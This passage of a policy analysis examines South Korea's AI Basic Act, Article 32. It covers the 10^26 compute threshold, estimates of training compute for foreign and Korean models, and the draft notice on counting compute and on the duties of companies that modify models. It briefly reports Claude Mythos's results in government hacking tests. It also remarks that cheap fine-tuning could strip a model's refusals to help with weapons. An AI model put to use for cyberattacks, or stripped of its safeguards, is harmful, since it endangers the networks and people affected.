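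The risk condition requires a risk of grave effects on life, safety or rights, and does not mention superintelligence. A model can create such a risk long before it surpasses people at everything, for example by giving a small group the skills to shut down hospital networks. Reading superintelligence into the condition would also make the other two nearly pointless. Any superintelligent AI would be the most advanced AI of its day, so the technology condition would exclude nothing further. Its developer would need to take safety measures whether training had used 10^26 operations or a tenth of that, so a compute condition could only wrongly exempt some developers.

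To decide that no model in the world meets the risk condition, as this defence requires, officials would have to examine the leading models one by one, even those whose developers publish little about their tests. Neither newspaper describes such a review or names a model that the ministry assessed and cleared.

Alternatively, the ministry may refuse to infer what developers don't disclose. A regulator has good reasons not to impose duties based on an outsider's estimate, which the company could dispute and the regulator could not easily prove. On this view, Epoch's figures have no legal weight until xAI confirms them or the ministry obtains xAI's records. But an official who held this view would probably say that the ministry knew of no qualifying model, or that it could not tell whether one existed. Both newspapers reported a stronger claim, and neither they nor Ryu mentioned secrecy as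 the reason. The policy would also give developers a reason to withhold their compute figures.

The remaining explanation is that officials were mistaken about compute. The best evidence is Ryu's sentence, which attached the figure of about 10^26 to a kind of AI that, in his account, the leading companies had not yet built, as if the number marked a level beyond existing models. Kyunghyang Shinmun's version, in which no model in the world reaches the standard, gives the same impression. That claim would have been easier to defend when the Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, two months before Grok 3 came out. Officials may have kept an assumption from the drafting period without checking it against newer models.

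The evidence best supports the explanation that Ryu was mistaken about compute, but it isn't conclusive. He may have meant only that no model of that size was superintelligent, which is true of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In that case he was right about the models but described the law as much narrower than its text. Either way, the ministry could still defend the conclusion that no foreign model triggered the duties by making a reasoned case under the risk condition, but it has not published one for any named model.

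Ryu's post also suggests a political reason for a generous reading. He promised that Korea would watch foreign regulation and never be the first country to apply a rule. He compared the trust provisions, which the law's drafters had designed to work only where citizens' lives and basic rights might be harmed, to a car's brakes. Announcing that the safety duties applied to nobody yet suited the ministry's policy. It also reassured Korean companies in the week when they were most worried about the new law.

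A foreign developer should be careful about relying on the ministry's statement. The ministry was discussing the models that existed in January 2026, gave no reasons that a developer could apply to a new model, and did not issue a formal ruling. If a company's own records show 5 × 10^26 operations, it has met the compute condition regardless of what officials told the press, and it still has to assess the other two conditions.

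### Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Newer models have made the January statement harder to maintain. Anthropic, an American developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies and institutions because the model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had entered the Korean debate by September. There is no known ministry ruling on whether Article 32 covers either model, and no known public estimate of their training compute.

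| Model | Public compute estimate (FLOP) | Relation to 10^26 | Known ministry view under Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | About 4.6 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | About 4.6 times | Not named; covered by the January statement that no model qualified |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | About 5 times | Not named; covered by the January statement that no model qualified |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None known | Unknown | None known |
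| GPT-6 Astra | None known | Unknown | None known |

Some of the leading models of 2026 have very probably passed 10^26, because xAI appears to have done so in early 2025 and developers have bought many more chips since then. This doesn't establish a figure for Mythos or Astra specifically. Test results don't either, because developers can also improve a model with better data and methods.

In late April, Bae Kyung-hoon, who heads the ministry and is a deputy prime minister, discussed Mythos's capabilities in a Facebook post, according to ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "한국정부도 미토스 테스트...AI가 보안 규칙 바꿔"*. He cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved challenges at that level before April 2025. The institute also had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network ten times. Mythos completed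 the attack three times and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did less well in a simulation of industrial control systems, although the institute warned against concluding that it was weak in that field generally.

Bae wrote that the Korean government had also tested the cyber abilities of "the latest model", as far as public access allowed. Officials found that they could make considerable progress towards finding vulnerabilities and planning attacks with prompts alone, without advanced programming. ZDNet Korea's headline describes this as a test of Mythos, but the article's quotations from Bae do not name the model.

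Mythos would probably meet the decree's technology condition. It was clearly among the most advanced models when it appeared, and Bae quoted the British institute's judgement that its cyber abilities were a step above those of earlier frontier models. There is also a strong case that it meets the risk condition, because a successful attack on a hospital, bank or power company can affect many people's safety and rights. The case is weaker because a simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended network and Anthropic's restrictions reduce the chance of misuse. But if developers have to assess their AI without safeguards, as argued above, the restrictions would not help exempt Mythos from Article 32, and it would probably meet the risk condition too. Its status would then depend on its training compute, which Anthropic has not made public.

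In response to the tests, Bae promised faster repairs of serious vulnerabilities, security checks on important infrastructure and, in the longer term, systems that use AI to defend against AI. He also argued that Korea needed strong models of its own to protect its security. In the remarks ZDNet Korea reported, he did not mention the Act's safety duties for developers.

The ministry then approached Anthropic directly. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reports that, at a meeting announced on 11 May, officials asked the company to share information about vulnerabilities, and Korea's AI safety institute discussed working with it on model safety. The newspaper calls Mythos a "high-performance" model, which is also the ministry's name for AI under Article 32, but the newspaper's description is not a legal classification. Such cooperation may get the ministry useful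 information sooner than a formal procedure would, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill, whereas Article 32 would oblige the company to submit the results of its safety work.

In a column for ZDNet Korea, lawyers on the AI team at Bae, Kim & Lee also asked whether existing law could deal with a model like Mythos, which finds flaws and devises ways to exploit them. They described the Act's safety duties as falling on developers of AI for high-risk fields. This blurs the line between Article 32 and the rules on high-impact AI, and they did not apply the compute threshold to Mythos. They were mainly concerned with organisations that use such models, and argued that authorities should judge these organisations more by whether their technical defences can respond in time to attack code written by AI than by whether they have followed a legal checklist.

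By September the discussion had moved to the pace of AI development. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, reports Bae's argument that a leading country can choose to slow down, but a country still catching up is in a different position. The report mentions Astra, a model that some people call the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. Bae wanted to speed up research and industrial use while keeping brakes that work when there is danger.

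Article 32 sets the Act's safety duties for the most powerful models, so the ministry's reading of it now has practical consequences. If officials still reserve the duties for superintelligence, they can leave out Mythos and Astra as they left out the Grok models. To apply the three conditions as written, they would need the developers' compute totals and a reasoned assessment of the risks. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that the legislators sponsoring an August bill think the present law lacks an adequate system for managing high-risk models.

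## Korean models measured against the threshold

Outsiders have to guess at the training compute of Grok 4 or Claude Mythos Preview because the developers don't publish it. Korean technical reports, by contrast, usually give the number of active parameters and training tokens, which are the only inputs to the standard formula for estimating training compute. For the largest Korean models with both figures, the formula gives between about 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is 50 to 100 times higher.

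### The sovereign model programme

Most of these models come from a single government project. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also enforces the compute rule, pays for a contest among Korean companies to build "sovereign" foundation models, which are general-purpose models the companies train themselves so that the country depends less on American and Chinese suppliers. The ministry supplies the teams with chips and eliminates some of them after each round.

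The second round ended on 18 August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* (이, 2026) reports that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced by narrow margins and Motif Technologies was eliminated. The ministry plans to choose the final two teams early in 2027.

Korean models still trail the leaders, but by less than before. In January, the best Korean model scored 32 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By August, the best Korean score was 47, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score overall at 63.

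### Estimates from the technical reports

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 operations

SK Telecom also worked out a compute budget from its hardware. It planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days and expected 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second from each, for a total of 2.548 × 10^24 operations. That total is 29 per cent above the formula's result, but it was planned rather than measured, and the company later raised the number of chips to 1,536. If all 1,536 had run for the full 75 days at the planned speed, the total would have been about 3.8 × 10^24, a twenty-sixth of the threshold.

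LG's first model in the programme, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) puts the computation at 1.52 × 10^24 operations. The formula gives the same number to three digits, so LG probably used it too, and the match doesn't independently confirm the figure. LG's total covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text.

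Both figures are also available for three models from the summer of 2026. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the successor to A.X K1, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's entry, and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) covers the model that the ministry eliminated in August. LG's newer model, K-EXAONE 2.0, has 750 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, but its download page, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, gives no token count. Naver was not among the four teams in the second round. Its entry in the table is the model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), whose name indicates 32 billion parameters.

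| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Distance from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 (company's plan: 2.5 × 10^24) | 51 times below (plan: 39) |
| K-EXAONE | LG | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 (LG's own figure) | 66 times below |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | About 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 59 times below |
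| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 15 billion | About 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 93 times below |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 13.2 billion | About 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | 101 times below |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG | 37 billion | Not on the model page | No estimate | Would need about 450 trillion tokens to reach it |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Naver | 32 billion, if all are active | Unconfirmed | No estimate | Would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach it |

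The two models without an estimate are almost certainly below the threshold too, since no developer in the table reports using more than 12.5 trillion tokens. LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging the original K-EXAONE and continuing to train it, so a full count should probably include the 1.52 × 10^24 operations used to train the older model. If LG trained the enlarged model on another 11 trillion tokens, that would add about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, for a total near 4 × 10^24. This would be the highest figure in the table, but only a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

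The formula doesn't count recalculation. To save memory while training A.X K2, SK Telecom discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. This amounts to a second forward pass, so the chips performed about 8 operations per active parameter per token instead of 6. Counting the extra operations would raise A.X K2's training compute from 1.7 × 10^24 to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

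Synthetic data, which other models write for training, also takes computation to produce. Roughly 6 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens in Upstage's main training stage are synthetic. If a model with 33 billion active parameters had written all of them, at 2 operations per parameter and token, that would add about 4 × 10^23 operations to Solar Open 2's 1.1 × 10^24. Upstage also trained twelve specialist models and merged their skills into the final one, and Motif Technologies used seven such "teachers". Whether a developer must count any of this depends on the ministry's counting rules, but no plausible answer would put these models over the threshold, since even ten times SK Telecom's planned figure for A.X K1 is only a quarter of 10^26.

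Korean models also aren't moving steadily towards the threshold. A.X K2 has a third more parameters than A.X K1 but the same number of active ones, and SK Telecom trained it on fewer tokens, so its estimated compute was about 15 per cent lower. SK Telecom nevertheless reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, which it attributes to better data. Motif 3 has the lowest estimated compute of the five, yet by 이's account it performed better than any other model from outside the United States and China. Differences of this size in training compute are evidently a poor guide to which Korean model is most capable.

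A.X K2 would not have reached the 10^26 threshold even if SK Telecom had trained it once on all of its candidate text. That pool held about 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than the company had the computing power to use. To reach the threshold in one pass, the model would have needed about 1 trillion active parameters, some 30 times as many as it has.

### How long 10^26 would take with the programme's chips

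President Lee Jae-myung wanted South Korea to prepare for losing access to Mythos, which the American government had put under export control and then only partly released. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave figures for the country's shortage of computing power at a presidential briefing on 16 July 2026. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026) reports him as saying that each company in the programme was receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Korea could match Mythos's performance with about 10,000.

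The ministry's August announcement listed the supply for the first half of the year as 768 chips per team. That is probably more exact than 753, because 768 chips fill 96 servers of eight, while 753 doesn't divide evenly by eight. The difference is too small to matter here.

The hardware formula gives the time a cluster needs to reach the threshold. A B200's peak speed is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, excluding a feature that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. At 40 per cent utilisation, 753 chips perform about 6.8 × 10^17 useful operations per second and would reach the threshold in 4.7 years, while 10,000 chips would take 129 days. Both times assume that every chip works on one model without interruption.

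The assumed 40 per cent utilisation looks generous. SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K2 on 512 B200s for about 70 days, using 8.2 trillion tokens. By the standard formula that was 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 5.2 × 10^14 per second from each chip, which is 23 per cent of the assumed peak. This achieved speed is more useful than any data-sheet peak because it comes from a real Korean training run on the same chip and can be used without choosing a number format. SK Telecom did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the B200's peak is about twice as high, so its utilisation by that measure was about 12 per cent.

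| Number of B200 chips | Time to 10^26 at 40% of 16-bit peak | Time at the speed SK Telecom achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 753 (Bae's figure for each company) | 4.7 years | 8.0 years |
| 1,000 (planned for each team, second half of 2026) | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10,000 (Bae's proposal) | 129 days | 221 days |

A larger cluster may do worse than SK Telecom's because more chips have to exchange data and more break down during a run, though an experienced team may do better. At 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak, 10,000 chips would need only 64 days.

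Bae's remark, as 서 quotes it, could mean that he wanted 10,000 chips for each company or for the whole programme. If three teams divided them equally, each would need more than a year to reach 10^26 operations, even at 40 per cent utilisation. Bae also didn't claim that a model like Mythos takes 10^26 operations, so the 129 days to the legal threshold could be shorter or longer than the time needed to train a Korean model like Mythos.

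The cost explains why the ministry hasn't supplied the 10,000 chips. Renting 1,000 B200s for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026), or 120 billion won for the three remaining teams. At the same price, a training run to the threshold on 10,000 chips would cost about 280 billion won if it took 129 days and about 480 billion if it took 221. That is between two and four times what the ministry plans to spend on chips for all three teams in half a year. When the president said the government should buy chips as quickly as possible, Bae answered that the budget authorities would have to provide the money.

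In August, Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said the government was discussing a new form of support beyond the existing one. He cited growing competition in AI and moves by major countries to treat AI models as strategic assets for national security. He did not announce a number of chips.

If one team does get 10,000 B200s for six months, whether its model meets the compute condition will depend on how efficiently the engineers use the chips. The total would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, which is above the threshold, but 8.3 × 10^25 at SK Telecom's achieved speed, which is below it.

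### A safety duty with no Korean developer under it

Min, the privacy adviser, complains that the law is largely symbolic, and the complaint fits Korean developers so far. The government agrees that no domestic model meets the threshold, and the technical reports support this, with training compute far below it.

Korean developers do some safety work that the law does not require. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on examples of how to handle dangerous requests, sorted into 50 combinations of subject and task, and also tried to reduce needless refusals. LG reports a score of 99.8 for K-EXAONE 2.0 on KGC-Safety, up from 96.1 for the first version, though LG wrote the test. Seoul Shinmun reports that the ministry's evaluators also praised LG's management of model risks in the August round of the ministry's contest. The contest thus gives companies a reason to care about safety that the law does not.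 But the contest ends when the ministry has picked its winners, and these efforts are no substitute for a legal duty to monitor incidents and report to the minister.

The government's own plans include a better example of a model the threshold would miss. The government wants a security model before the end of 2026 and intends to make it by training one of the sovereign foundation models intensively on security data. This extra training would use a small fraction of the original compute, so the finished model would almost certainly stay far below 10^26, and Article 32 would not apply to it however well it performed. The government would have deliberately made the model good at computer security, and knowledge of how to find flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

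The safety duties might not apply even to a Korean model that crosses the 10^26 compute threshold. Officials could read the technology condition as covering only the best model in the world, which would exclude a model that still trailed the leaders by 16 points.

### Korean and foreign companies

Another Korean worry is *yeokchabyeol*, or reverse discrimination, in which a regulation burdens domestic companies more than foreign ones because the authorities can reach domestic companies more easily. Three days before the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea ran a headline quoting a demand that the law not put Korean firms at such a disadvantage. Few of those raising this concern are named.

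The worry about reverse discrimination against Korean companies doesn't fit the compute threshold. Every Korean developer in the table is below 10^26, and any developer above it is foreign, so if the ministry enforced Article 32 today, only foreign companies could have to comply. CCIA, the American trade association, made the opposite complaint for this reason. Reverse discrimination is a more serious possibility under the labelling rules, which apply to Korean and foreign services alike but are easier for the ministry to enforce against a company with offices in Seoul.

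Article 32 could later put Korean companies at a disadvantage because their compute is easier to check. Anyone can estimate the compute of A.X K2 or Solar Open 2 from public documents, and LG published a total for K-EXAONE. The ministry would know about a Korean model above the threshold within days of its technical report, and probably sooner, since it would have paid for the chips. It has no comparable information about Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. A Korean company that crossed 10^26 might therefore have to file safety reports while a foreign competitor with a larger model kept its compute private without the ministry contacting it. The duty to appoint a representative in Korea gives officials someone to ask, but it doesn't make the foreign company's records public.

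The ministry could solve this problem by using its power to demand compute totals from foreign developers. Raising the threshold would only postpone it. If nothing changes, Korean companies will have a reason to publish less, and outside researchers would lose some of the most useful documentation that any developers provide.

### Whether the threshold deters growth

One of ZDNet Korea's anonymous sources feared that unclear risk criteria would discourage companies from developing very large models. LG is among the companies closest to building such models. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, called a large increase in model size a strategic choice LG had to make to compete with the leading global models. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) quotes him as saying that small models alone can hardly close the gap with the big foreign companies. LG aims to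 equal or beat their models at the same scale. In the remarks reported there, he doesn't mention the threshold or any other regulation.

Lim had reason to sound ambitious on the day LG won its place in the next round, so his silence about the law proves little. The technical reports are better evidence because they include the companies' reasons for not building bigger models. LG AI Research attributes the small size of earlier domestic models to a relative shortage of AI data centres and chips in Korea. SK Telecom sized A.X K1 to fit a fixed budget of chips and days, and Upstage also designed its training around a fixed compute budget. A company using one-fiftieth of the threshold's compute doesn't scale back its plans because of the threshold.

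The threshold could deter a team with thousands of chips, though probably less severely than the anonymous source feared. With 10,000 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation, a run crosses the threshold on day 129. A developer that stopped on day 125 would finish at about 9.7 × 10^25 and have no duties under Article 32, and losing 3 per cent of training would barely affect the model. A company planning to use twice the threshold would have to give up much more training to avoid the duties. It would also already be spending hundreds of billions of won, far more than a risk assessment and an incident team would cost. The threshold would probably lead developers to stop a few models just short of 10^26 without keeping the Korean industry from growing.

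The ministry could reduce even this effect by deciding what the risk condition means before any team gets that far. It would also be judging a model it had financed as a national project, so a decision that the model posed no grave risk would look self-interested unless the ministry had published its criteria beforehand.

### The ministry's case for a high number

The ministry presents it as an advantage that the duty reaches no Korean company. An official told ZDNet Korea that cases the law would regulate immediately were extremely rare, apart from the labelling of AI output, which he called a worldwide trend. This addresses the burden on business, but not Min's complaint about what the law achieves or the worry about enforcing it against foreign companies.

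So far, the 10^26 threshold has not reduced regulation for the developers of the five Korean models with a complete estimate, which also weakens minimal regulation as an argument for it. All five models are below 10^25 too, so none would have had safety duties if the ministry had chosen that threshold in 2025. The closest is A.X K1, and even SK Telecom's planned figure for it is only a quarter of 10^25.

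The 10^26 threshold gave the developers room to grow, and they may need it soon. Each remaining team is due to have 1,000 chips in the second half of 2026. Six months of uninterrupted training on those chips would come to 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, or 8.3 × 10^24 at the speed SK Telecom achieved. Under a threshold of 10^25, the programme's next models would be close enough to the limit for their developers to start counting operations carefully. Under 10^26, they can ignore the matter until they have roughly ten times as many chips, which is what Bae asked the president for in July.

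## The 2026 draft notice on counting compute and carrying out the duties

The ministry intends the notice under Article 32(3) to specify which operations count towards the threshold of 10^26 and what a developer must do after passing it. The notice has gone through two known drafts.

### From the first draft to the second

The ministry released a first draft in September 2025, along with the other subordinate rules. The second draft is called the Notice on Methods for Implementing the AI Safety Assurance Obligation, and BSA (2026) filed comments on it on 24 August. The Korean version of BSA's comments calls the text a *jejeongan*, a draft of a new rule rather than of an amendment, so the 2025 draft evidently never took effect. There is no known final version or public reply from the ministry, so it is unclear whether officials have since adopted or changed the text.

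BSA quotes the main provisions of the second draft. It is a party to the dispute because its members include companies that may fall under Article 32, and it has little reason to quote provisions it likes. The table compares its quotations with what Bae, Kim & Lee and Baker Botts reported about the September drafts and what Eichen reported about the guidelines in early 2026.

| Subject | First draft notice, September 2025 | Guidelines, early 2026 | Second draft notice, August 2026 |
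|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "risk" | Possible harm to fundamental rights or public safety, if technically foreseeable | Risks to life, safety and fundamental rights | Likelihood of harm to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights, together with its severity |
| First report of an incident | Within 7 days | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Later reports of an incident | Required, but Baker Botts gives no deadlines | At 7 and 15 days | At 7 and 15 days |
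| Submission of safety results | 3 months after confirmation, 1 month after a material change or new risk, then yearly | 3 months after the determination, 1 month after a change that raises risk or a new risk | Not quoted by BSA |

The new definition of risk, at least as BSA quotes it, is no longer limited to technically foreseeable harm. Developers of the largest models are sometimes surprised by what their models can do. A developer could have argued under the first draft that a harm nobody foresaw was not a "risk", but under the second it would have to argue that the harm was unlikely or mild.

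The ministry shortened the first incident deadline from seven days to 24 hours some time between September 2025 and early 2026. The August draft would therefore write into law deadlines that firms already knew as advice. The rules on counting compute also seem to be moving from advice into law. Bae, Kim & Lee found them in the draft guidelines in 2025, and the 2026 draft puts the basic rule in the notice itself.

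### Which operations count

Article 3(2) of the draft starts broadly. The total includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", according to BSA. A second clause then lets developers leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". In short:

counted compute = all training-related computation − computation that did not substantially improve the AI

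Ordinary preprocessing adds little to the total. For example, using a model with 1 billion parameters to filter 50 trillion tokens of text takes 10^23 operations, at 2 operations per parameter per token, which is a thousandth of the threshold. Other activities can change the total much more, but the passages BSA quotes do not mention synthetic data, failed runs, distillation or reinforcement learning. The 2025 draft guidelines covered the components of the total, but Bae, Kim & Lee's summary doesn't list them. Until the ministry publishes something more specific, developers have to decide how the general rule applies to these cases.

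Computation lost to a breakdown is the easiest case. If a cluster fails on day 40 and the engineers restart from a copy saved on day 38, the developer can leave out the two lost days because they contributed nothing to the finished model. A run abandoned because the method didn't work is less clear. None of its computation survives in the final model's parameters, but what the engineers learned from it helped them train the next model better. The word "actual" supports leaving such runs out, and most developers would presumably read it that way.

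Recalculation to save memory, which SK Telecom used for A.X K2, could matter more, because it adds about a third to the operations of a whole run. A run that hardware logs put at 1.2 × 10^26 operations would come to 9 × 10^25 by the standard formula. The repeated operations are training-related, but a developer with more memory could train the same model without them. The draft guidelines of 2025 accepted both theoretical estimates and hardware logs, so two developers with identical runs could fall on opposite sides of the threshold by choosing different methods. The ministry could prevent this by adding one sentence on whether to count recalculated operations.

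Answers vary most for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a student with 20 billion active parameters is trained on all of it.

| What the developer counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| The student's own training: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
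| The teacher's writing as well: 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) more | 1.1 × 10^25 in total |
| The teacher's original training too, assumed to be 3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 in total |

The middle figure fits the quoted wording best, because writing text for a student to learn from looks like data preparation, and the text clearly improved the student. The same reasoning applies to synthetic data in general. Counting the teacher's own training would have odd results, because every small model that learned from a very large one would exceed the threshold, and the same 3 × 10^26 operations would be counted again for each student. Yet "any training-related computation" is broad enough for someone to argue that the teacher's training counts, and a student often gains abilities that it could never have acquired with 1.2 × 10^24 operations alone.

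In reinforcement learning, the model generates far more text than it learns from. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 50 trillion tokens of trial answers and then learns from a tenth of them, the writing takes 10^25 operations and the learning takes 3 × 10^24. It would usually be wrong to exclude the operations spent writing the rejected answers, because many training methods judge an answer by comparing it with the others, so the bad answers help the model learn which ones are good. A developer might still want to exclude them, since that would reduce the total from 1.3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24.

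The Korean text of the exclusion also uses the ordinary word for performance (*seongneung*) where the English version has "capabilities". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but does not obviously improve its performance, so a developer could argue for excluding that computation. Excluding it would be harmless, because safety training is normally a small part of the total and nobody should avoid it for fear of crossing the threshold.

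BSA is right to ask the ministry to define "substantial contribution", because the draft does not say how large a contribution must be to count as substantial. The exclusion cannot bring a model at four or five times the threshold below it, as the calculation for Grok 3 and Grok 4 showed. For a model at 1.05 × 10^26, however, excluding 5 per cent of the computation would take it out of Article 32's scope. The clause also says that computation "may" be excluded, which presumably lets the developer make the first calculation and leaves the ministry to dispute it afterwards.

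### Who owes the duties

The duties fall on the developer of an AI that meets the decree's three conditions. According to Eichen, a company that outsources the work can also count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. Article 3(1)2 of the draft notice adds any AI business operator whose substantial modification brings an AI within Article 32 for the first time. BSA reads this as giving such an operator the full set of duties.

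Suppose company A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it. Company B takes the model and trains it further with 1.2 × 10^25 operations:

9 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^25 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

The modified model is over the threshold. If it also meets the technology and risk conditions, and B's training counts as a substantial modification, B has to manage the risks of the whole model throughout its life, even though B did only about 12 per cent of the computation. A did the rest but has no duties under Article 32, because its own model stays below the threshold.

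Small changes in the figures could also reverse B's result. If slightly more than a sixth of its further training made no substantial contribution, B can exclude that part and drop below 10^26. If A actually used 8.7 × 10^25 operations, the total is only 9.9 × 10^25. B may be unable to check A's figure, particularly if it downloaded the model from the internet and has no contract with A. A firm could therefore acquire the duties without knowing it, or prepare for duties that it doesn't have. The draft would work better if a developer just below the threshold had to give its compute total to anyone who modifies the model.

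A chain of modifications makes the allocation stranger still. If B adds only 9 × 10^24 operations, the model stands at 9.9 × 10^25 and nobody has duties. A third company that then adds 2 × 10^24 brings it to 1.01 × 10^26 and could bear all of them, with 2 per cent of the computation. (The European Union looks instead at how much a modifier adds relative to the original model.)

Routine fine-tuning, which BSA worries could trigger Article 32, is very unlikely to do so through compute alone. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, and company B would have to do this nearly 17,000 times to add the 10^25 operations that separate A's model from the threshold. B's actual training run would cost about $17 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, and a company that spends that much on someone else's model can also afford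 legal advice on Article 32.

Fine-tuning might trigger the duties in another way. Eichen lists the guidelines' examples of substantial modification:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters (his text has "retaining", presumably a misprint);
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or its risks;
- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with high-impact AI;
- changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use.

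The last two need no training, so they can't move a model across the compute threshold. They matter only because they can make a model meet the risk condition. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations might pose no grave risk as a writing assistant, and its developer would then have no duties. If a power company connects the same model to its grid controls, the model might meet the risk condition for the first time, and the power company would have brought it within Article 32.

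The outcome is less certain when the model already had duties attached. According to BSA, the draft notice makes an operator responsible when its modification makes an AI subject to Article 32, which can't happen if the AI is already subject to it. Eichen's description of the guidelines has no such restriction. In the earlier example, the bank that uses a very large model for loan decisions may well acquire safety duties under the guidelines, but under the notice those duties might stay with the original developer alone. The notice would prevail because only it is binding.

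The parameter test also has a problem. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, so even a short, cheap run passes the one-third mark. A cheaper technique leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones, often less than 1 per cent of the total. It would fall short of the mark even if it removed the model's refusal to help with weapons. The example about changed risks should cover that case, and it is a better guide to what matters. BSA is correct that the notice itself gives no definition, but the ministry could start from the guidelines' list and drop the fraction.

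### What a modifier can know

BSA makes a stronger argument about fairness. A company that fine-tunes a model doesn't receive the original training data, test results or list of known weaknesses, and it may not know the architecture. It still has to manage risks "across the entire AI lifecycle", including stages it took no part in. BSA concludes that the party with the least information would bear the whole burden of documentation. It asks the ministry to limit a modifier's duties to the risks its own modification creates, and not to hold the original developer automatically responsible for what modifiers do later.

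Under this proposal, B in the example would assess the effects of its 12 per cent, A would still have no safety duties, and nobody would have to examine the dangers already present in the base model. A model above the threshold would then receive a less complete assessment if two companies had trained it than if one had.

B can also do more than the argument implies. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, requires access to the finished model but not to its training data. B can therefore test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or leaks private information, whichever company's training caused the problem. But it can't explain why A chose certain data or what A saw in early tests. A workable rule would make B responsible for testing the whole finished model, excuse it from documenting A's decisions, and require A to share the results it has.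 Korea's rules for high-impact AI contain a partial precedent. According to Eichen, an operator that has not materially changed a system may adopt some of the developer's safety measures as its own.

BSA also wants the notice to say that Article 32 applies to AI models and not to AI systems. It had raised this distinction in objecting to the draft decree, but the passages it quotes from the notice still refer only to "AI". If a company builds a product from three models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each, the system's combined total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations passes the threshold, but no single model reaches it. Counting each model separately is more natural, since the Act's test concerns computation used for training, and developers train models.

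Before the Act took effect, BSA had asked for the duties on high-impact AI to attach to the system rather than the model. This is consistent with its request that the safety duties attach to models, because high-impact status depends on how a product is used, while training compute is a property of the model. But even if the safety duties attach to models, information about products is still needed, because most incidents occur after another company has put the model to use.

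### Identifying, assessing and reducing risks

Eichen's account of the guidelines is the most detailed public description of the duties. It is unclear how much of this detail the notice would make binding.

A developer first sets up a risk management programme that covers the AI's whole life. The developer uses research, past incidents and red-teaming to look for errors, bias, security weaknesses, possible misuse and what Eichen calls systemic risks. It must document the results and update them every quarter.

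The developer then assesses how serious each risk is. The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Their independence addresses a conflict of interest, since the engineers want to finish the model and the sales staff want to sell it. A company with thousands of employees can set up such a group easily, but a modifier such as company B might have to hire outsiders.

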